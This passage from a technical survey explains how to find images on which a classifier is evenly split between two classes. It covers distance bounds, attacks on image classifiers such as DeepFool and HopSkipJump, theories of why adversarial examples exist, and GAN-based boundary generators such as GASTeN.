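The average of 1.06 comes from one small network and gives no guarantee for any particular image. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) derived an error bound for the same kind of search. They computed the gradient once, at the original image, and looked for the smallest distance t at which g reaches zero along the line it defines. They solved this one-variable root-finding problem by bisection and by Newton's method, which repeatedly moves to where the current slope predicts a root. Bisection was more reliable, and they think this is because Newton's method may find a later crossing instead of the first.

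For more than two classes, they offer two strategies. The first searches separately for a tie with every other class, each time along a different gradient, and keeps the shortest distance. The second makes a single search, using the logit of the current class minus the highest of the other logits. It takes much less computation when there are a thousand classes, but it usually gave longer distances. With the first strategy, a third class may score higher than the two tied classes at the chosen point. In that case, the label changed earlier on the line, so t is still an upper limit on the distance, but the image at t is not on the boundary.

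Let d be the true distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues prove that, for images close enough to the boundary,

t/ρ < d ≤ t,

where ρ is a number between √2 and 2. The right-hand side holds at any distance, because the label changes at t or earlier. The left-hand side needs two things to be true near the boundary. The gradient at the image must point roughly towards the nearest tie, and the boundary there must be nearly flat. A value of ρ of about 1.461 gives the largest radius for which their proof works. If the search finds a crossing at t = 0.5, for example, the true distance is between 0.34 and 0.5.

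The radius grows with the smallest slope of g near the boundary and shrinks with its greatest curvature. It is infinite for a linear g. Calculating it for a real network would require knowing g almost everywhere, so Brau and colleagues estimated it as the shortest distance at which any image in a sample of test images broke the bound. They used the shortest distance found by any of three other methods as the true distance. The most computationally intensive of these methods needed between 30,000 and 51,000 evaluations of the network per image. The table shows their results for bisection with a separate search for each class, on digits, clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs.

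| Dataset | Average t | Average best distance | Ratio | Estimated radius for ρ ≈ 1.461 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.467 | 1.172 | 1.25 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.385 | 0.255 | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.483 | 0.283 | 1.71 | 0.13 |
| GTSRB | 1.667 | 1.204 | 1.38 | 0.58 |

These ratios are well above 1.06, even though the averages leave out the images farthest from the boundary. The networks differ from the ship-plane network in many ways, including their activation functions and inputs, so the gap has no single obvious explanation. Still, the ratios suggest that a search along the gradient can overshoot by much more than 6% on conventional image classifiers.

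Only 11 to 16% of the images in these tests were within the estimated radius, and the estimate can be too large. Brau and colleagues checked it by looking for label changes at distances below t/ρ, where the bound rules them out. They found none within the radius for MNIST and GTSRB, but a few for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (one image in each dataset according to the text, three and five according to a figure caption). Even one exception shows that the true radius is smaller than the estimate, so on these networks the bound is well supported but not guaranteed. Brau and colleagues also ignored the limits on pixel values, so some of their ties may not be valid images.

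### Starting from noise

A search can also begin from random noise and aim for a confidence of one half in each of two classes. A natural loss is

L = −½ log pₛ − ½ log pₜ,

which is smallest when both confidences are 0.5 and all others are zero. Unlike the condition g = 0, this loss also pushes the remaining classes down.

The search will most likely produce more noise, because the loss depends only on the confidences, and many tiny changes can add up inside the network to correct them without forming a cat or a dog. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) describe the same problem in *Prototype Generation* for feature visualisation, which creates images that strongly activate part of a network. Maximising the logit of one class without constraints produces images with none of that class's features. Their own method begins by adjusting noise until all classes are about equally likely, and uses the result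 as a neutral starting point. This shows that an image can produce a tie without looking like any of the classes.

An even split is a weaker target than a high logit. A search that maximises the cat logit can always improve its score by adding more evidence for a cat, but a search for an even split is finished once the confidences match, whether both logits are 4 or both are 1. One remedy would be to minimise a loss such as −(zₛ + zₜ) + c(zₛ − zₜ)², which rewards a high sum of the two logits, zₛ and zₜ, and penalises the difference between them with weight c. The search would then favour adding features of both animals.

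Tagade and Rumbelow steer the search towards more natural images with two extra constraints, called regularisers, which could also be used for two classes. The first penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses static. The second randomly rescales, rotates and shifts the image during the search, so the result can't depend on the exact position of a few pixels. Of 125 combinations, the best used scales from 0.7 to 1.3, rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to half the image.

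If the search applies random transformations to the image, it should average the loss over the transformed versions, not g itself. If g is 5 for one version and −5 for another, the average of g is zero although neither version is a tie. Even when the loss is averaged, an image will rarely be an exact tie in every version, so the last step should be a short search for the tie on the untransformed image.

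It would also be harder to tell whether the regularisers had worked. Tagade and Rumbelow warn that regularisers can make an image attractive without making it informative about the model, so they compared the activity their generated images produced inside the network with the average activity for 100 real photographs of the same class. On ResNet-18, a widely used image network, the average correlation was 0.54 for the generated images, 0.50 for individual photographs of the class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. There is no comparable set of photographs for an image halfway between a cat and a dog. One could compare it with each class separately, but a picture containing both a cat and a dog might match both classes as well as a picture of a single intermediate animal.

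## How equal-confidence images relate to adversarial examples

The nearest tie to a photograph usually looks like the photograph, and so does an adversarial example made from it. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph x as a cat and labels an adversarial copy x′ as a dog. Because the labels differ, cat must tie with some other class for the highest score somewhere on the line between x and x′. This tie is closer to x than x′ is, so if the difference between x and x′ is too faint to see, the difference between x and the tie is too.

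A photograph can be very close to an image on which the classifier is evenly split. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, altered ImageNet photographs just enough to make an Inception-ResNet network mislabel them. The root-mean-square change in pixel values averaged 0.000526 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.13 of a brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The network's label changes somewhere between the original and the altered photograph, so the nearest tie was, on average, even closer to the original.

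Suppose an image clearly shows a cat, but the classifier is split evenly between cat and dog. A tiny change that tips the classifier toward dog produces an adversarial example. The same kind of change to a double exposure of a cat and a dog does not, because the correct label is unclear on both sides of the decision boundary.

### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

An attack is a method for making adversarial examples. Some attacks search for any mislabelled image within a fixed distance of the original. They usually raise the classifier's loss as far as that limit allows, so they continue past the boundary after crossing it. Attacks that search for the closest crossing stop just past the boundary. Others require the classifier to be confident in the wrong label, and may have to go much further.

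He and colleagues ran two versions of an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The first stopped as soon as the label was wrong. The second continued until the wrong class led by 40 logits, which leaves the correct class with a confidence of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. On CIFAR-10, the average root-mean-square change was 0.82 brightness levels for the first version and 2.86 for the second. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.073 and 0.214. The second version's images were about three times as far from the originals, so their distance is a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest equal-confidence image.

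An example from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary shows how much a search's objective can affect how far away the image it finds is. On their ship-plane network, they minimised the loss for the label "plane" within a distance of 0.5 from one image, a limit they took from earlier work. The search ended 0.494 away, while the closest flip point they found was only 0.178 away. The directions from the original image to these two points differed by just 12.7 degrees. If the boundary were flat there, the line to the farther image would cross it at a distance of about 0.182. Most of the extra distance therefore seems to come from where the search stopped rather than its direction, and bisecting back towards the original would remove most of it.

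Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the distance-limited search makes the network look less vulnerable than it is. One image is weak evidence for this, because they picked it as an illustration and another image might give a much smaller or larger gap. The network is also small.

Their objection to using one limit for every image has better support, because the distance from an image to its closest flip point varied widely across their training set. For example, the closest flip point they found for one image was 2.14 away. If no flip point is closer, a search within 0.5 of that image would find nothing, which wouldn't show how robust the network is near it.

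### Repeating the linear step

DeepFool is an attack that aims for the closest crossing. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built it by repeating the linear estimate of the distance to a tie, |g|/‖∇g‖:

1. At the current image, compute this estimate for every class other than the original label.
2. Choose the class with the shortest distance, and move the image to where the linear approximation puts the tie.
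3. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise, compute new gradients at the new image and repeat.

Suppose only one direction x matters and g = (x − 4)² − 1, starting from x = 0. The nearest tie is at x = 3. At the start, g is 15 and its slope is −8, so the linear estimate puts the tie at x = 15/8 = 1.875, well short of 3. The next three steps reach 2.70, 2.97 and 2.999. A single linear estimate is unreliable when g is curved, but each new estimate starts closer to the tie. With many pixels, the gradient also changes direction from step to step, so DeepFool can follow a bent path, while the search that Brau and colleagues analysed stays on one line.

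In this example the steps never cross the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that in practice, too, DeepFool often converges to a point on the boundary, so they multiply the total change by 1.02 to push the image across. In the example, this moves x from 3 to 3.06, where the wrong class has a confidence of about 0.53. Without this factor, DeepFool is a method for finding equal-confidence images.

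DeepFool takes whichever step looks shortest at the time, so it may miss the closest tie, but it still crossed the boundary between classes close to the original images. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, its average change was 0.19% of the length of the image, treated as a list of numbers. The figure was 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. This comparison favours DeepFool because the researchers gave the fast gradient sign method a single step size, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, so it changed many images more than necessary. A slower optimisation method that also adapted to each image made changes only slightly larger than DeepFool's on most of the smaller networks.

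### Finding the boundary from labels alone

DeepFool needs gradients, but an online classifier may return only a label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this case. It starts from an image that has a wrong label, such as random noise or a photograph of another class, and moves along the boundary towards the original photograph. In each round, it tries a small random move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move straight towards the original, and it keeps the result only if the label stays wrong.

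The attack also uses the labels to estimate how sharply the boundary bends. If the boundary were flat, about half of the sideways moves would stay on the wrong side. The attack shortens the moves if far fewer do, because the boundary then curves too much over that distance to be treated as flat, and lengthens them if half or more do. The search has converged when even a tiny move towards the original restores the correct label.

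On three ImageNet networks, the attack's median distance from original to adversarial example was 12 to 24% larger than that of DeepFool, which uses gradients. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly smaller. Labels alone are therefore enough, at least on these networks, to find boundary crossings almost as close to the original image as those found with gradients. But the attack needs many labels, because each random move requires one and the attack throws away the information from rejected moves.

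HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the rejected moves as well. It first bisects between the original and a mislabelled image to get very close to the boundary. From that point x, it takes B random directions u of length 1, moves a small distance δ along each and records the labels. It then computes

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u,

where φ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average v points approximately straight across the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.

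An example with two pixel values shows why. Suppose the boundary is vertical, with wrong labels to its right, and the four directions are (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). The first two lead to wrong labels, so φ leaves them unchanged. The last two lead to correct labels, so φ reverses them to (0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6). The average is (0.8, 0), which is perpendicular to the boundary because the parts along the boundary cancel. Far from the boundary, all four labels would agree, so the average would be zero.

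The attack therefore needs an equal-confidence image, or one very close to it, in every round. It steps from there in the direction v, bisects back towards the original and repeats. Chen and colleagues prove that, for two classes and with exact gradients, this procedure converges to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The equal-confidence image closest to the original has this property, but so can one that is only closer than its neighbours on the boundary.

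More recent attacks use fewer label queries by locating the boundary less precisely. *ADBA* (2024) uses an approximate boundary distance to choose the better of two directions, and reports better results than four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet networks. This comparison doesn't require an exact tie, so an attacker who wants the equal-confidence image itself can bisect at the end.

### Near the boundary but not on it

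In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang, who developed DeepDIG, object to treating adversarial examples as samples of the boundary because they are close to it but are not "borderline instances". They count an image as borderline only if it resembles real ones and the classifier's confidence in the two classes differs by at most 0.0001.

The claim follows from this definition, since nothing makes an attack stop at so small a gap. Even the barely mislabelled image in the DeepFool example has a gap of about 0.06, almost 600 times the limit, although it is only 2% past the tie in distance. An image just past the tie is accurate enough for measuring robustness, but one cannot assume that its two confidences are equal, and an image misclassified with high confidence can be far from any tie.

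Adversarial examples are good starting points for finding equal-confidence images. On the CIFAR-10 classes automobile and bird, DeepDIG's bisection between two adversarial images succeeded for 70.6% of pairs on a ResNet and 73.7% on a GoogLeNet. The success rates were only 12.1% and 14.0% for pairs of random training images, and 13.6% and 38.5% for pairs of images with similar features. DeepDIG's altered images were still recognisable as automobiles and birds but lost their colours, so on CIFAR-10 they are not as close to the originals as images from a good adversarial attack.

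### The surroundings of an adversarial example

He and colleagues examined whether the boundary around an adversarial example differs from the boundary around an ordinary image. They started at an image, moved in small steps along a random direction, and recorded the distance at which the label first changed and what it changed to. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 directions, all at right angles to each other, with steps of 2 brightness levels. On MNIST they used 784 directions, as many as an image has pixels, and moved both ways along each one.

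Around images that had only just crossed the boundary into a wrong class, the label changed almost immediately in most random directions, nearly always back to the correct class. Only about half of the directions would lead back across a flat boundary, so the region of wrong labels must be narrow around these images. Ordinary images were usually farther from the boundary in random directions, and those directions led to a wider mix of classes, especially on MNIST.

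A change that only just pushes an image across the boundary is therefore easy to undo. A defence called region classification labels an image by majority vote over many slightly altered copies. With 100 copies, it restored the correct label for 95% of such images on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. OptMargin, an attack later designed by He and colleagues, produces images that stay mislabelled under small random changes. It searches for an image that the classifier mislabels both unaltered and after each of 19 fixed shifts. Region classification gave the correct label for only 1% of these images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The extra robustness required changes about twice as large on MNIST and 37% larger on CIFAR-10.

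OptMargin's images still had unusual surroundings, though on MNIST neither the shortest nor the median distance alone could separate them from ordinary images. He et al. therefore trained a small network to detect them, using the sorted distances and the shares of directions that led to the most common neighbouring class, the top two and the top three. The table shows the detector's errors on normally trained classifiers.

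| Dataset | Attack used to train the detector | Ordinary images flagged | Bare crossings missed | OptMargin images missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Bare crossing | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bare crossing | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

The detector worked well on attacks like those in its training data. When trained on OptMargin images, it also worked well on images that barely cross the boundary, but the reverse was not true. It did worse on images from the fast gradient sign method, which lie farther past the boundary. Even when trained on them, it missed 32.9% of them on CIFAR-10 and flagged 20.0% of ordinary images.

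These results show that surroundings can reveal an adversarial example, but not that the detector would stop an attacker who knew about it. None of the attacks was designed to imitate the surroundings of an ordinary image, and He and colleagues leave open whether an attack could do so. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 100 examples, and measuring the surroundings of a single image took up to about 70 seconds.

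### Tilted boundaries

None of this explains why decision boundaries pass so close to photographs. A network that labels most new photographs correctly must separate the classes in some sense, yet almost every photograph has an image very close to it that the network labels wrongly.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the way small changes add up. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and every pixel shifts by ε in whichever direction pushes the score toward the wrong class, the score changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With enough pixels, shifts too small to see could change the score a lot.

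Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reply that the score also grows with n, so the change need not grow relative to the score. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s. The changes needed to fool it were just as visible as before. This is only a partial test, because enlarging a digit adds pixels but little new detail. With more independent detail, the contributions to the score might partly cancel while the adversarial shifts still added up.

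The other counterexample is simpler. Every image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half. Its equal-confidence images have a grey right half, so they look halfway between the classes to people as well. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs therefore need not have any adversarial examples.

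Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that photographs fill only a thin part of the space of all images. The boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but outside it the boundary can tilt in almost any direction. Suppose cats have u = 10 and dogs have u = −10, while a second quantity v stays between −0.001 and 0.001 for both. A classifier with g = u puts every cat 10 units from the boundary, where g = 0. A classifier with g = u + 1,000v also labels every animal correctly, because the second term never exceeds 1 in size. But its gradient has a length of about 1,000, so a typical cat is only 0.01 units from a tie. This boundary is tilted towards the data, and the nearest tied image differs from the cat almost entirely in v, which hardly varies among real images.

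The example shows that accuracy does not limit how close a boundary can be, but not why training would produce the tilted classifier. Tanay and Griffin point to overfitting. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a weak penalty on large weights) led to strong adversarial examples. But their mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain why networks share their mistakes, since accidental tilts would be unlikely to agree. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, notes that an image which fools one network often fools others, sometimes into the same wrong label.

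### Rare errors in many dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a case with a known correct boundary. The two classes were the surfaces of concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

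They proved that even rare errors must be close to most points. For a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when all errors lie together in a round cap on the sphere. In n dimensions, this greatest distance is approximately

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where p is the accuracy and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99 and n = 500, it is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches nearly that far. Doubling the distance would require an error rate below two in a million. Gilmer's group trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were always close to this optimum.

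In a simpler network, the boundary was an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), so the researchers could check every axis. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors on 20 million test points, even though most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length (325 in one passage of the paper, 394 in another). The deviations cancelled out for a random point, but an attack can choose a point for which they don't.

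The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors. With unlimited training data, the ellipsoid network reached a perfect solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method would be nearly perfect on these spheres even with a modest amount of data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result for classes that share one sphere. If a class takes up enough of the sphere, nearly all of its points lie close to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

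Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST to test how much this matters. They constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. A network with that error rate could have had a boundary several times farther away, so the geometry of rare errors cannot fully explain adversarial examples for digits. They also cite cases where adversarial training made networks more robust without reducing their test error. On the spheres, the theorem rules this out for networks already at the optimum.

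### Dimples and unnoticed features

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that photographs form a thin sheet in the space of all images and that the decision boundary runs alongside this sheet almost everywhere. In their model, the boundary moves close to the whole sheet early in training, because pushing it off the sheet is easier than turning it perpendicular to the sheet between neighbouring cats and dogs. It later develops shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the dogs. The shortest path from a photograph across the boundary then leads off the sheet, away from anything that looks like a photograph.

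This would explain why the nearest tie to a cat image looks like the same cat with faint noise instead of a cat turning into a dog. Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks whose data lay on a line in a plane or on a plane in three-dimensional space, and they also report supporting experiments on natural images. In the spheres study, however, the errors lie among the data themselves. That doesn't refute the dimpled-sheet explanation for photographs, because a sphere in 500 dimensions has only one direction off the sheet at each point, while photographs have a great many.

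Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial changes contain useful information. Photographs may have faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. If a classifier relies on these patterns, adding one typical of dogs to a photograph of a cat can change the classifier's label from cat to dog, even though people still see a cat. The classifier is split evenly between the two classes when the faint evidence for a dog balances the visible evidence for a cat.

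Ilyas and colleagues' evidence comes from an experiment, described here for cats and dogs. They alter each cat image slightly so that a first network labels it "dog", and each dog image so that the network labels it "cat". They then train a second network only on these altered images, with the wrong labels. The second network has never seen anything that looks like a cat labeled "cat", yet it labels ordinary cats and dogs with good accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it has learned the faint patterns, which also occur in ordinary photographs.

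Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric alternative to the features account. In a simplified picture, ordinary cats lie at height 0, and the first network's boundary runs below them at −ε. The altered cats, now labelled "dog", lie at −2ε. If the second network's boundary passes just above the altered cats, at −ε, it matches the first network's boundary, and ordinary cats fall on the cat side. The same argument applies to dogs, with the heights reversed. But it depends on the second boundary staying close to the altered images. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the altered cats at −2ε from the altered dogs at 2ε, but it would run through the ordinary photographs and leave their labels undecided. The features account doesn't need this assumption, though it doesn't specify where the boundary runs.

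The two accounts are compatible, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge. In the tilted example, suppose v were slightly but reliably higher for cats than for dogs. Giving v a large weight would then help a classifier distinguish cats and dogs that are hard to tell apart by u, but it would also put the boundary close to every photograph. Using v would improve other networks' accuracy in the same way, which would help explain why networks share adversarial examples. Of the explanations here, a combination of faint features and directions in which photographs hardly vary fits the evidence best, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes in a particular network.

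### Boundary images after adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces some or all of the training images with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. The network must then give the same label to every image within a chosen distance of a photograph, so the boundary has to move away from the photograph. How far it moves depends on the data and the distance measure.

He and colleagues compared networks with and without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the training increased the average distance to the bare crossing from 0.82 to 3.83 brightness levels. On MNIST, the distance rose only from 0.073 to 0.088. This may partly be because the training limited how much any single pixel could change, whereas these averages measure the change over the whole image. The fast gradient sign method, which stays within the training's limit, fooled the MNIST network on 91% of images before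 adversarial training and 6% after it. But the CIFAR-10 training used the same kind of limit, so the limit cannot fully explain the small increase on MNIST.

In random directions, the boundary moved farther from ordinary images on CIFAR-10 but closer on MNIST. The nearest tie and the tie in a typical direction can therefore move in opposite ways. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on ordinary images also fell from 96% to 86% on a sample of 100. Shamir and colleagues would expect this drop, because deeper dimples require the boundary to turn more sharply, and it may miss small groups of images.

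In 2026, Paiton and colleagues found boundary points showing that adversarially trained networks still have many ties among valid images. These points don't show how far the training moved the boundary. The distances from 2018 may not apply to networks trained with newer adversarial methods.

The changes that move an image to the boundary look different when the classifier has been adversarially trained. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an MNIST classifier that Madry and colleagues trained this way. To fool it, an attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that image changes designed to alter the output of adversarially trained ImageNet networks also altered people's judgements.

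Two of the geometric accounts may explain this. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt, so that the shortest path across it stays close to realistic images. Stronger attacks during training brought adversarial examples closer to realistic images, which fits the conjecture. In Shamir and colleagues' account, adversarial training makes the dimples so deep that the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the sheet of photographs, though a slightly longer step off the sheet would still change the label. Faint noise could then still produce a tie, though it would not be the tie nearest to the original image.

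An equal-confidence image between 9 and 4 on such a network should therefore look like a 9 with part of its loop faded, and people might also be unsure which digit it is. This is inferred from adversarial examples, which lie past the point of equal confidence. The network's behavior also doesn't fully match human vision, since some of the altered digits from Madry's classifier still contained pixel patterns that mean nothing to people.

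## Keeping the search among realistic images

A tie that looks like a photograph with faint noise, or like two overlaid photographs, shows little about what the classifier treats as halfway between a cat and a dog. Searching over the latent codes of a generative model can avoid such images. If the generator G turns a code z into an image G(z), a tie satisfies g(G(z)) = 0, where g is still the logit difference.

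Bisection also works between the codes of a cat and a dog, because a generator's output changes continuously with its code. The intermediate images differ from those made by blending pixels. For example, blending the pixels of a 7 and a 1 gives a 7 with a half-transparent top bar, while blending their codes may give a digit with a short, solid bar.

### Why changing the code changes visible features

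If the code changes by a small amount δ, the image changes by about Jδ, where the matrix J holds the derivative of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. The logit difference then changes by about ∇g · Jδ. If the generator can't produce faint static, no choice of δ will add it, however strongly the classifier reacts to static. The search therefore has to reach a tie by changing features the generator can vary, such as the shape of an ear or the length of a stroke.

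In the previous section's example of a tilted boundary, g = u + 1,000v, cats have u = 10 and dogs have u = −10. A search over pixels can reach a tie by changing v by about 0.01. A generator that has learned what the animals look like keeps v between −0.001 and 0.001, so g can be zero only if u is between −1 and 1, which makes the tied image about halfway between a cat and a dog.

This example also illustrates the main objection to the approach. The realistic tie doesn't show that the classifier reacts a thousand times more strongly to v than to u. Someone who saw only that image would conclude that the classifier separates cats from dogs much as people do, even though the image's appearance is partly due to the generator.

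The generator also leaves out nearly all of the boundary. For digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the ties between two classes typically form a 783-dimensional surface. A generator whose code has 256 numbers can produce at most a 256-dimensional set of images, and the ties within that set typically have 255 dimensions. Most of the omitted images are static and smears, which the generator is meant to exclude, but some may be realistic images that were missing from its training data.

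### Training a generator against the classifier

One family of methods trains the generator itself to produce images on which the classifier is evenly split. These methods use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. An extra term in the generator's loss can pull its images towards the classifier's decision boundary while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

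Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, used the loss

L = L_GAN + β · KL(U‖p),

averaged over generated images. L_GAN is the generator's usual loss, p is the classifier's list of confidences, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of K classes a confidence of 1/K. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it equals

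KL(U‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ,

which is zero only when every class has the same confidence. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty competes with realism.

With two classes, the penalty is smallest at an even split. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this on two Gaussian clouds of points in a plane, where the generated points gathered near the boundary, more or less closely depending on β. But with ten classes, the penalty is smallest when each has a confidence of 0.1. An image with a confidence of 0.499 in each of two classes, and the remaining 0.002 shared equally among the other eight, has a penalty of 4.5. This is not much below the 5.3 for an image with a confidence of 0.998 in a single class. The method therefore favours images that give the classifier similar confidence in all ten classes, and these need not look like a mixture of two particular classes.

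This target made more sense in the work the penalty comes from. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) describes a GAN with the same kind of penalty that generates "boundary" samples at the edge of the training data, where ideally no class should get a high confidence. Sun and colleagues wanted data to make classifiers more robust, so they did not need a tie between two chosen classes. Their generator receives a class label along with its random code, and they added the generated images, with those labels, to the classifier's training set.

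Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *GASTeN*, did aim for ties between two classes. GASTeN stands for generative adversarial stress test networks, and it trains in two stages. The GAN first learns to produce realistic images of both classes. Training then continues with the loss

L = L_GAN + α · |p − 0.5|,

where p is now the classifier's confidence in one of the two classes. The quantity |p − 0.5| is the confusion distance, which is 0 at a tie and 0.5 when the classifier is certain. Its mean over a set of generated images is the average confusion distance, or ACD.

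A confusion distance below 0.1 means that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, or that g is between about −0.41 and 0.41. The average (ACD) is harder to interpret, because it is 0.1 both when p is 0.6 for every image and when 80% of the images are exact ties and the classifier is certain about the rest. A higher temperature also lowers the ACD without moving the boundary, so the ACDs of two classifiers are comparable only if both are similarly calibrated.

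GASTeN has trouble making images that are both realistic and close to the boundary. *GASTeNv2* (Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve this by restoring convolutional layers that the original had replaced with linear ones and by testing a different loss. The table shows results for classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 3s with 92% to 96% accuracy. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the features of generated images with those of real ones; lower values mean the two sets are more alike.

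| Filters in the classifier | Version of GASTeN | FID | Images with p between 0.4 and 0.6, out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original | 5.8 | 2,620 |
| 1 | New layers | 20.5 | 6,756 |
| 1 | New layers and loss | 26.6 | 6,613 |
| 2 | Original | 7.8 | 2,021 |
| 2 | New layers | 20.7 | 4,777 |
| 2 | New layers and loss | 28.6 | 5,482 |
| 4 | Original | 11.8 | 1,579 |
| 4 | New layers | 24.7 | 4,595 |
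| 4 | New layers and loss | 32.8 | 5,074 |

The new layers more than doubled the number of images near the boundary, but the FID also rose. The FID can rise without the drawings getting worse, because real 5s and 3s are mostly easy to tell apart, and a set of ambiguous digits would differ from them even if a person had drawn every one. With the new layers, the images near the boundary had about the same FID as the full set, so by this measure they were about as realistic.

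The new loss replaces the confusion distance with ½ log σ² + (p − 0.5)²/(2σ²), which comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on 0.5 with variance σ². Because σ² stays fixed during training, the logarithm is a constant and only the ratio α/σ² affects the generator. Halving the variance therefore has the same effect as doubling α, although Teixeira and colleagues see an advantage in being able to adjust the variance, and with it the tolerance around a tie. The real change is that the distance is squared, so its gradient shrinks as p approaches 0.5.

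Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) had more trouble with the original GASTeN when they used it to collect boundary images for clustering in *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*. They generated 15,000 images for each of 15 combinations of a classifier and a pair of classes from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. On average, the classifier's output was outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 for 86% of the images, and the FID of the remaining images was about 250 points higher than that of the full set. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because FID becomes unreliable for small sets. An average of only 2,100 images remained, and Teixeira and colleagues did not compute FID for fewer than 2,048.

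A trained GASTeN generator produces new images near the boundary without further search. These are unlikely to be exact ties, but one can find a tie by bisecting between the codes of two images that the classifier labels differently. However, the generator works for only one two-class classifier and must be retrained for another.

One can test whether the classifier or the generator is responsible for the ties by showing the same images to other classifiers. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues did this for a different purpose in *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*. They replaced GASTeN's classifier with the average of 50 classifiers of varying design, each trained on a separate part of the data, hoping to produce images that any classifier should find ambiguous. They then tested two larger networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer (ViT), on the results. For 9s and 8s, the ACD was 0.08 for the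 average of the 50, but 0.48 for ConvNeXt and 0.39 for the ViT, which means the two networks had average confidences of 98% and 89% in their predicted labels. The gap was similar for dresses and T-shirts and for chest X-rays.

Teixeira and colleagues conclude that the two networks are overconfident. They may be right, but an average of 0.5 can also come from 25 classifiers that are certain of a 9 and 25 that are certain of an 8, so the images may not have been ambiguous to any of them. Human labels would help to decide, and they list the lack of such labels as a limitation. Either way, the result helps to answer the objection about the generator, because ConvNeXt was not split on these images, as it would have been if the generator alone determined where the ties fall. The test can't reveal ties on images that the generator never produced.

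### Blending codes layer by layer

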